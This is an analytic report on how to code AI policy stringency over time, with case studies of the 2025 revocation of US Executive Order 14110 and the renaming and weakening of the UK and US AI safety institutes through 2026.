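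The same thing can happen within one duty if its scope also changes. A law that binds a fifth of developers scores 0.20. If the government replaces it with a voluntary code for all developers, the score rises to 0.33, even though no developer is required to do anything. This is the scheme's worst failure, and the only real protection is to print the category and scope next to every score, so that readers can see that "binding, 20%" has become "voluntary, 100%".

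Hale and colleagues face the same difficulty. They treat the step from 1 to 2 on a scale as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which they call a strong assumption that won't suit every use. As a check, they fitted the kind of statistical model that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from answers to individual questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with their simple index. That is reassuring for the tracker, but the close match is probably partly due to the pandemic. In its first months governments brought in many measures almost at once, and when the parts of an index move together, most ways of adding them up give similar results. AI policies don't move together in this way, and a government can drop a duty on developers in the same month that it expands its testing body.

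Ranked levels also lump different rules together. In spring 2020, the volunteers gave Britain's and France's stay-at-home orders the same level, although only France required people to fill in a form before leaving the house. In the illustrative scheme, a duty to publish a one-page summary and a duty to let officials test a model before release both have a bindingness of 1, so only the weight can distinguish them. For reasons like these, Hale and colleagues advise readers in their working paper to base any analysis of a specific country on the underlying policies and never on an index alone.

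### Which day counts

A single legal change can have six dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Announcement | An official says that the change is coming |
| Adoption | The legislature passes the law, or the president signs the order |
| Publication | The final text appears in the official journal |
| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law |
| Application | People have to start obeying a particular obligation |
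| First enforcement | An authority first acts against someone who hasn't obeyed |

For an executive order, several of these dates can fall on the same day. For a large statute, they may be years apart, and different obligations in the statute can start to apply on different dates.

The Oxford volunteers scored a policy on the days it was in place, regardless of when it was announced. The exception was government spending, which they recorded once, when the government announced it. The general rule works well for a school closure, which usually takes effect within days. It is less informative for AI laws, because a government can pass a law and then postpone its obligations before anyone has had to obey them. A coder following the Oxford rule would record no change in that case.

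The obligations therefore need two series. The applied series contains the obligations that apply on each date, so a new duty counts from its date of application and a withdrawn duty stops counting on the day its legal force ends. The scheduled series contains the obligations that would apply on one fixed future day under the law as it stands on each date. It changes on the day an act enters into force. Both series use the same formula, except that in the scheduled series application is 1 if the duty is due to apply on the fixed day.

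An invented example shows how the two series treat a duty with a score of 0.40. Under the original law, the duty applies from January of year 3, and an amendment moves that date to January of year 5.

| When | What happens | Applied series | Scheduled for January, year 4 | Scheduled for January, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | A minister announces the law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July, year 1 | The law enters into force | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
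| October, year 2 | The amendment enters into force | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| January, year 3 | The old date of application passes | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| January, year 5 | The duty applies | 0.40 | Series has ended | 0.40 |

The postponement never lowers the applied series, which just doesn't rise in year 3 as planned. This is easy to overlook on a chart, so it helps to draw the originally planned line as well. In the scheduled series, the result depends on the fixed day. If that day is in year 4, the amendment removes the whole duty, but if it is in year 6, the amendment removes nothing. Both results are correct, since the law will require less than originally planned in year 4 and the same in year 6. A coder who picks the day after seeing the results can therefore make a postponement look like a repeal or like no change, so the coder should choose the day in advance and preferably show results for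 a second one. The main real case is the EU's delay of its high-risk obligations.

Neither series should use the announcement date, although it is the easiest to find, because governments drop or rewrite many of the changes they announce. Changes of framing should be dated by announcement, because a speech or a new name for an office is enough to change how a government presents a policy. For these, the coder records the date of the first official use of the new words.

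The date of first enforcement goes in a separate column and doesn't affect the score. A long gap between the date a duty starts to apply and its first enforcement may mean that nobody is enforcing it or that everybody is obeying it, and the dates alone don't show which.

Sometimes no official act marks a change, as when a testing body stops publishing reports. The coder can then record the dates of the last report and of the first evidence that reports have stopped, and place the change somewhere between them, since the evidence doesn't support a more precise date.

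It is best to store the data as a list of events, each with all its known dates, and to calculate the daily series from the list. Hale and colleagues note that researchers can convert either format into the other. They chose daily entries partly because these are easier to match with infection figures. AI policy has far fewer events than pandemic policy, and with a list a coder can change a dating rule without coding everything again.

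### Three tracks and no grand total

The formula covers only obligations. The two established indices show why it would be a mistake to include everything else governments do about AI safety in the same number.

A slowdown in a total score can hide continued tightening in some kinds of policy. The average OECD score in Kruse and colleagues' index rose from 2.78 to 3.09 between 2010 and 2020, much more slowly than in the decade before. Over the same period, the score for limits and standards rose by 0.67 and the score for market-based policies by 0.51, while technology support fell by 0.25. When Kruse and colleagues left technology support out, the index kept rising after 2011. Part of the fall in technology support may reflect the move to cheaper auctions, which isn't necessarily a weakening of policy.

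The Oxford team faced a different form of this problem when governments began to apply different rules to vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because one score per country no longer described anyone's situation. Hale and colleagues' working paper therefore splits ten of the indicators and gives separate indices for the two groups, along with averages. Across the 140 countries with such rules, the gap in the Stringency Index averaged about 7 points in 2022, but in France it reached almost 52, so an average of the two scores would have fitted neither group.

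The AI policy series has separate tracks for what governments require, what their testing bodies can do, and what terms governments use to describe both.

The obligation track assigns scores to what developers or agencies must do, using the formula and the two series above. A coder can add up the scores within one jurisdiction, but the sum should be interpreted cautiously because the scores are ranked categories.

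The capacity track covers a public AI testing body's mandate, funding, staff, access to models and published work. These come in different units, and there is no good way to convert between them. A body that gains 20 staff but loses pre-release access to one company's models may be better or worse off. So the coder records each item in its own unit and marks whether it has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

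The framing track records dated changes in name, vocabulary and stated purpose, without scoring them. A coder could invent scores, perhaps a point for each time "safety" disappears from a title, but people would then be tempted to add them to the other scores.

One act can lead to entries in several tracks, on different dates. Suppose a minister renames a testing institute in February and cuts its budget from the next financial year. The new name goes into the framing track in February, and the cut goes into the capacity track at the start of that financial year. If the institute never had the power to make developers do anything, the obligation track does not change.

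A single total could make two different changes look the same. Suppose one government renames its AI safety institute and changes nothing else, while another keeps the old name but quietly makes the reporting duty from the earlier example voluntary. If a coder scored the renaming at −0.27, both governments would have the same total, although only the second would have released eight companies from a legal duty.

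## How much did revoking the 2023 US executive order remove?

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 is harder to code than its single line of text suggests. The order ran to 110 pages, the longest in American history according to Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* (2024), and contained more than a hundred separate instructions. By January 2025, officials had finished carrying out many of them and were still working on others. A few had become proposals that were not yet binding.

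An executive order directs the president's officials. It can place a duty on a company only if an official uses a power that Congress has granted. So for each provision, a coder has to find out what officials had done to carry it out by January 20, 2025, and what happened to the results afterward.

### The reporting duty on developers

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 came closest to regulating AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, who owned the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws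 and dangerous capabilities. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The section required only reporting, so a company could release a model whatever the tests had found.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

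The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies. Bullock (2024) writes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that presidents had mainly used it for one-time surveys of an industry, and that the Commerce Department had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

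Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) described the result as a standing duty for developers to share their safety test results. But Bullock calls the survey a one-off, and ThePrint called it a pilot.

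The score depends on which description is right. If the survey was a one-off, a company that had answered it had nothing more to report until the next one. A later Commerce proposal suggests that it was a one-off. BIS proposed in a draft rule dated September 11 (Federal Register, 2024) that companies that had completed the survey should report any changes since then every quarter. It would have had little need to propose this if the survey already required updates.

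Under the draft rule, a company that planned to train a model above 10²⁶ operations within six months, or to acquire a large enough cluster, would email BIS each quarter. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more to answer any follow-up. BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

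Bullock thought the rule might be the most significant AI regulation the United States had yet proposed, but also called it a procedural measure that required little more than an email or two every few months. Both judgments are reasonable, because the rule would have demanded little at first but would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to safety or national security. Companies that refused to answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

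Critics objected to the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that Biden had stretched a law about producing and stockpiling goods to cover disclosures about software. Bullock replied that Section 705 is broadly worded, that Congress has widened "national defense" to include critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis. The developers didn't contest the principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

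These companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the reporting duty was less stringent than its text suggests. It still added something, because a company decides what to share and when under a voluntary promise.

The public comment period on the draft rule closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office on January 20, 2025, so no company then had a legal duty to report every quarter.

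### Duties on agencies, guidance and finished tasks

Most of the order concerned the government itself. Brookings described the guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget as perhaps the order's most consequential product. Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to assess, test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18, issued that October, set rules for buying AI. Both memoranda created continuing duties and were in force on January 20, 2025.

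The order assigned the guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on red-team testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST published risk frameworks, which were voluntary for companies. The order also required the president's advisers to draft a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum gave instructions to defense and intelligence agencies and formally chartered the US AI Safety Institute.

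Many other instructions were one-time tasks. For instance, the Treasury had to report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks, and Commerce had to report on models whose weights anyone can download. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the order's first year. Because these one-time tasks were finished, they already scored 0 before the revocation.

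The figure of one hundred covers only the first year, though, and several instructions had later stages:

- Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess its AI risks at least once a year. They finished the first round in January 2024, so the second was due around the end of January 2025.
- A council of federal data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews, and agencies then had 180 days to check their datasets for material that could help someone build weapons. If the council used all its time, the reviews were due on January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation.
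- Commerce had to report on ways to label AI-generated content and then write guidance, after which the budget office had to tell agencies how to label their own content. With the full time allowed at each stage, the last step was due in June 2025.

### What Trump's orders ended

Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It lists Executive Order 14110, the 2023 AI order, between an order on COVID vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The list does not include the budget office's memoranda or the national security memorandum on AI.

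Executive Order 14148 ordered reviews of such follow-on measures. Two White House policy directors had to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The National Security Advisor had 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda Trump should rescind.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order directed three White House advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Executive Order 14110, and it commissioned an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation ended Biden's order but did not settle what would happen to the actions agencies had taken under it, as Brookings' *New OMB Memos Signal Continuity in Federal AI Policy* points out.

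The legal powers behind the order also remained in force. Commerce's authority to run surveys under the Defense Production Act comes from a 2012 executive order, which isn't among the 78 revoked. Biden had also cited emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks when he told Commerce to propose requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers train powerful models. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the national emergency behind those powers remained in effect. Commerce could therefore still collect information from developers after January 20, though it no longer had to.

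### What happened to each part

The quarterly reporting rule was still on Commerce's list of planned rules in September 2025, months after the order was revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the list, which put the rule at the "final rule stage". An agenda entry commits an agency to very little, and officials may just have left it there. A 2026 summary of Commerce's next agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't list the rule as pending or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect trade. A coder therefore has no withdrawal date to enter and shouldn't substitute January 20, the date the order was revoked.

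The budget office's memoranda stayed in force for another 73 days. On April 3, 2025, the office issued M-25-21, which Mintz's *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes as rescinding and replacing M-24-10. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, replaced the purchasing rules in M-24-18.

Much of the old system survived the change. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* lists chief AI officers, governance boards and compliance plans among the new requirements. Agencies must also apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, a single category that replaces Biden's separate ones for rights and safety. It covers AI used as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, and critical infrastructure. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reports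 that, as under Biden, the budget office lists uses it presumes to be high-impact and leaves the final decision to each agency.

The framing changed more clearly than the obligations did. The White House (2025) promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and MeriTalk quotes an April 7 fact sheet that recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Both belong in the framing track. To score the obligation track, a coder has to compare the two memoranda requirement by requirement. For example, Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* names waivers for high-impact uses as a key difference, but waivers lower the score only if the old memorandum had no equivalent.

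NIST's voluntary guidance did not depend on the order once NIST had published it. Developers could still follow it after the revocation on January 20, so it has the same score before and after. But Section 4.2 of the order had required developers to report how their models performed in tests based on the guidance, and without that requirement they had less reason to use it.

The national security memorandum went to the National Security Advisor for review. Only the president could end it, so a recommendation to rescind would not have been enough. A coder therefore needs a later presidential act that names the memorandum. An obvious place to look is Trump's next batch of revocations, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Without such an act, the coder should mark the value as unknown from March 6 instead of assuming that the memorandum survived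 or lapsed.

### Before and after scores

The table applies the illustrative formula with a weight of 1 and a scope of 1 throughout, since each provision covered the people or agencies it was meant for. It leaves out provisions on visas, hiring and DNA orders, which did not regulate how anyone builds or uses AI.

| Provision | State on January 20, 2025 | Who it bound | Jan. 19 | Jan. 21 | April 4 |
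|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting developers' reports | One survey done; instruction still running | Government | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposed | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly infrastructure risk assessments | Second round due | Government | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Security reviews of federal datasets | Probably unfinished | Government | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
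| Guidance on labelling official content | Probably unfinished | Government | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| M-24-10, agencies' use of AI | In force | Government | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 (M-25-21) |
| M-24-18, agencies' purchases of AI | In force | Government | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 (M-25-22) |
| NIST guidance | Published | Voluntary | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| National security memorandum | In force | Government | 0.67 | 0.67 | Unknown |
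| More than 100 first-year tasks | Completed | Nobody any longer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the most debatable. The instruction to Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis" was clearly in force, so the row scores at least 0.67 as a duty on government. A coder who accepts the White House's description of a standing duty on developers would enter 1, but would then have trouble dating the end of that duty. The survey rested on the Defense Production Act and was an agency action, which the revocation did not automatically cancel. The duty would have ended when Commerce stopped asking for reports, and no official act marks that date.

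The scores for the two replacement memoranda are also provisional. If a close comparison showed that M-25-21 covered only three quarters of the uses that M-24-10 covered, its score would be 0.50, and the series would record a loss of 0.17 on April 3.

The rows add up to 5.00 on January 19 and 2.33 on January 21, a fall of 2.67. Three of the agency tasks account for 2.00 of that fall, so together they count three times as much as collecting safety reports from the developers of the most powerful models, which is hard to defend. If each of the three tasks had a weight of 0.25, the fall would be 1.17, and the reporting provision would account for more than half of it.

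### Was it the only federal duty on developers?

By revoking the order, Trump removed the main federal instruction to make the companies building the most advanced models disclose their safety tests. This is commonly read as removing the only federal duty on those companies, but if the survey was a one-off, they had no continuing duty for him to remove.

Besides reporting, federal obligations aimed at developers included export controls. On January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation, Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, which among other things put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Thompson Hine (2025) reports that some of the rule's requirements were to take effect on May 15, and that Commerce announced on May 13 that it was rescinding the rule. BIS officials were told not to enforce it. In September, Export Compliance Daily still described the formal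 repeal as planned.

In the applied series, the weights rule scores 0 on January 20. The revocation did not affect the rule, so in the scheduled series its score for any day after May 15 is above 0 both before and after the revocation. A binding duty on some developers therefore remained scheduled for almost four months after Trump had supposedly removed the last one.

General laws also applied throughout. Executive Order 14110 noted that using AI does not excuse a company from consumer protection law. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single exporter by letter. In 2026, after Trump set up a voluntary review of models before release, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's latest frontier model. In response, HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questioned how voluntary the review was.

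The narrower claim that Trump ended Commerce's obligation to obtain developers' safety test results is better supported. That was a real cut, but judging by the survey and the draft rule, it changed Commerce's duties sooner than any company's.

### Did it remove little?

The revocation can also be read, conversely, as nearly symbolic, because agencies had completed most tasks and the main rule was unfinished. The table partly supports this reading, since the completed tasks score 0 on both sides, the budget office's memoranda continued, and no developer had a quarterly report due. BIS also noted in September 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use.

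However, counting finished tasks gives too much weight to the first year. Officials had done the work with short deadlines, much of it reports and guidelines, but later stages would have put some of that work into practice. For example, the order required officials, within 240 days of completing the government's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure, to take steps toward making them mandatory. Revoking the order removed that requirement, and with it a possible route from voluntary guidance to binding rules for companies.

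The unfinished Commerce rule is the more important case. It scores 0 in both the applied and scheduled series because a proposal is not law, so its disappearance also scores 0. Yet in October 2024 Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt some version of it soon. BIS expected the number of companies above the threshold to grow as AI developed, although it could also raise the threshold. A reporting duty that covered between zero and 15 companies in 2024 might have covered considerably more by 2026.

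The revocation's score still should not include the lost rule. Bullock had warned that a new administration could scrap the proposal, and it could have done so without revoking the order. Commerce might also have weakened the rule before finishing it, or lost in court. The coder should list proposals in a separate column, with dates but no scores, so that readers can see them without mistaking them for law.

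So the revocation removed few duties that bound companies at the time, and several that bound agencies. Its largest effect may have been on rules that did not yet exist, and neither series measures that effect.

### One date for six months of changes

The events connected with Executive Order 14110 were spread out over time, so setting everything connected with it to 0 on January 20, 2025, the date of its revocation, would misdate some of the changes.

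| Date in 2025 | What happened | Effect on obligations |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Commerce's duty to collect reports and the unfinished agency tasks end |
| January 23 | Executive Order 14179 orders a review of actions under the old order | None yet |
| March 6 | Advice on national security memoranda is due | None without a further act |
| April 3 | M-25-21 replaces M-24-10 | Agencies' duties change in detail |
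| May 13 | Commerce announces the end of the diffusion rule | Export duties due two days later fall away |
| July 23 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | None directly |

The Action Plan followed from Executive Order 14179. LexBlog's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance, Boost Innovation* (2025) reports that the plan includes more than 90 planned federal actions and doesn't have the force of law. The plan belongs in the framing track in July.

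Entering everything on January 20 would show a fall from 5.00 to 0 in one day, almost twice the 2.67 fall in the table. It would also create a second error in April. Because the coder would already have set the Biden memoranda to 0, they would have to enter the Trump memoranda as new duties worth 0.67 each. The series would then show the Trump administration tightening AI policy by 1.33 that month, when it had replaced Biden's requirements with similar ones and described them as a cut in bureaucracy.

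## Did renaming the UK and US institutes change what they do?

Neither the UK AI Safety Institute nor its US counterpart could order a company to hand over a model, so renaming them doesn't change the obligation track. Any real effect would appear in the capacity track. The events of 2026 make it worth adding independence to that track, meaning how free each institute is to choose what it tests and publish its findings.

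The dates of changes matter as much as the before-and-after comparison. If an institute loses its director in spring and is renamed in autumn, a simple before-and-after table will make the renaming look responsible for the effects of both.

### The UK's new name came with new work

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. He promised in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's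 *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described these as priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start.

Yet Kyle announced several changes in the same three documents. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and announced work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. These changes add to the institute's mandate, so "won't change" was wrong, although critics of the new name might have feared a narrower one.

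The mandate may also have narrowed. Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programs. This changed nothing if the institute had never worked on bias. If it had, Kyle either ended that work or moved it elsewhere, and moving it would be a small case of what Bauer and colleagues call dismantling by shifting arena. Kyle was presenting the change as continuity, so his account is weak evidence of whether the mandate narrowed. A coder should check the institute's research plans from 2023 and 2024 and, if bias appears in them, find out whether the other programs took over the same work.

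The letter and the statement give little support to the fear that the new name meant the institute was dropping the risk of AI systems escaping human control. That fear arises because some people use "AI safety" mainly for that risk, and "security" for the risk that criminals or hostile states misuse AI. Both the letter and the statement cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from "the models themselves", and Kyle added that the government could not afford to ignore them.

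### What the British critics objected to

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of advanced AI in defence. This use brings its own risks, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the systems and may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate these risks, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. To prevent this, Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

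Kyle and Khlaaf could both be right, because Kyle was defending the choice of topics and Khlaaf was asking who does the testing and for whom. An institute can study the same risks as before and still become less willing to fail a system its government wants to buy.

The February press release shows why the worry is reasonable. It also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to explore using AI in public services and to help the economy grow. A separate government unit negotiated the deal, and nothing in the announcement gave Anthropic a say over tests, but the government now had a stake in the success of a company whose models its institute evaluates. The institute was not very independent of ministers to begin with. Kyle addressed it as a minister would address part of a department, writing that he had "instructed" it to test models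 of all origins.

| Capacity item | What is known about the UK institute after the renaming | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Crime research added; models of any origin; no focus on bias | Up, with a possible cut on bias |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year in 2026 | Unknown |
| Staff | One new team | Unknown in total |
| Access to models | Anthropic promised to keep working with the institute | No known loss |
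| Published evaluations | No count from before and after | Unknown |
| Independence | Closer ties to defence and policing; ministers can still instruct it | Disputed |

The budget figure is an estimate. ABC News put the American center's allocation at $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That indicates the size of the UK budget but not whether it has risen or fallen since February 2025, and the government didn't give a cost for the criminal misuse team when announcing it. Kyle could have funded the team with new money or staffed it by moving people from other work, and the capacity track should treat those differently.

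The UK institute kept a large budget of $80 million under its new name, which suggests that it did not lose its purpose, and the changes that Kyle announced with the name mostly enlarged its work. A coder can enter both a change of framing and an increase in mandate on February 14, 2025, and leave the other items open until the accounts and publications provide enough evidence to code them.

### The first American renaming kept the job description

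The US AI Safety Institute was already in a weaker position before it was renamed. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, published in May 2025, the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and had no part in the AI summit in Paris that February. Both events belong in the capacity track at their own dates, months before the name change.

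Axios also found that the administration had first planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

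FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the center's main role as more or less unchanged. It would still evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, negotiate voluntary agreements with companies, help industry write voluntary standards, and act as the government's main point of contact for AI developers. Within a few weeks, the administration had used two names, one with "safety" and one without, for much the same list of tasks. This is fairly good evidence that officials chose the name separately from the mandate.

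The framing, by contrast, changed a lot. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page lists Lutnick's announcement under a title that calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which had no regulation to lift because its agreements and standards were voluntary. The promise counts as symbolic action in the series.

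Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy and might have objected to the renaming, also saw continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson thought the real test would be whether Congress gave the center enough money and authority. In May, Axios similarly suggested watching the resources the administration put into NIST, the center's parent agency.

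NIST describes the US institute as having been "re-established" as CAISI, which could lead a coder to record one closure and one new body. The series would then show a large loss and a large gain on the same day, neither reflecting a real change. Giving the body one permanent identifier and storing its names as dated labels is safer. Abbreviations would be ambiguous identifiers, because "AISI" meant both the British and the American institute until June 2025 and still fits the British one.

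### More access in May 2026

Eleven months after "safety" was dropped from its name, the center was testing models from five companies, up from two. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first made in 2024. NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released.

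These figures make it unlikely that the first renaming ended safety testing. But "more than 40" is a running total, so like the count of AI laws, it can't go down. A coder would need the date of each evaluation to see whether testing sped up or slowed after June 2025.

The number of agreements also doesn't show how much access each one allows. Axios reported that the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The new terms could give testers more or less time with a model, or restrict what they may publish. The capacity track should therefore record that more companies provide access, but that the depth of access is unknown.

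That second question became harder to answer over the summer. In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cited public reports that the center had removed documents about its testing agreements and asked why.

### Then the publications stopped

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out Executive Order 14409. The order, dated June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary testing framework.

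No official act marks the date of the pause, so the coder has to date it to a range, June 2 to June 30. The pause presumably began after Trump signed the order on June 2. By June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to the White House asking it to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). ABC News dates the first questions from Congress to August, so a coder who used that account alone would date the evidence about six weeks late.

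Budd and Khanna gave different reasons in their letters for wanting the reports. Budd argued that the center's research made American companies that build models and tests more competitive. Khanna was concerned that the center would not publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. It is unusual for a Republican senator and a Democratic representative to make the same request, so the halt in publication probably caused practical problems.

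By November the center had still not resumed publishing, according to ABC News. The pause had by then lasted more than four months. Published work clearly fell, but that isn't evidence that testing stopped. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described the center as part of the government's arrangements for testing models before release. Tests reported only to officials may help those officials a great deal, but they don't help a hospital or a foreign government decide whether to trust a model, and outsiders can no longer check whether the tests were any good.

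The administration has been just as reluctant to explain the wider framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### Leaders and lines of control

The center's leadership also changed several times in 2026. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor lasted a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director. ABC News reports that the successor resigned, but Khanna's letter cites reporting that the White House ousted both men. The letter names them as Collin Burns and Chris Fall (spelled "Falls" in the letter). NIST was still quoting Fall as director in May, so the vacancy began between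 then and August 13.

The careful entry for the vacancy is "no permanent director", with the cause marked as disputed. A coder can record that without deciding whether the director resigned or was dismissed. The cause matters for independence, though, because removal by the White House would give the next director a reason to be cautious, while a departure for another job would just leave a gap.

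News reports suggest that the White House is taking more control of the center. On October 12, 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around April, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. In November, ABC News reported that White House officials had recently asked the center's staff to report to them informally.

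The evidence consists of anonymous accounts, but they come from different people. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, and ABC News cited two former officials. Senator Budd's June letter is consistent with their accounts, since he addressed a request about a Commerce Department center to Kratsios and Cairncross. This suggests that well before October a member of the president's own party expected them to make the decision, although he may have written to them only because they had a part in carrying out the June order.

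A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move, and others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right, and $10 million is not much for testing the products of companies this size. But the center could gain influence inside government while losing independence from it, so the capacity track should not let the gain cancel the loss.

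The written rules changed once, on August 19, when the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops commitments to protect data against suppression, delay and alteration, and omits a passage on independent review. The policy covers Commerce's agencies, and a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among those at risk. Both letters mainly concern census and economic statistics, and neither mentions AI testing in connection with the change. The revision can't have caused a halt that began in June, but it may have removed a rule that the center's staff could have invoked against the halt.

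### Did capacity change when the names did?

The second American renaming, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no precise date. The new name makes sense only after Trump's order of September 29, 2026 on the term "super intelligence", and Reuters was using the new name on October 12. The framing track should therefore show the change between those two dates.

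| Date | Change of name | Change in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | New crime team and wider testing role |
| June 3, 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | None that is clear |
| April 2026 | None | New US director dismissed within days |
| About April 2026 | None | White House officials reportedly invited to co-manage CAISI |
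| May 2026 | None | Agreements with three more companies |
| June 2–30, 2026 | None | Public reports stop |
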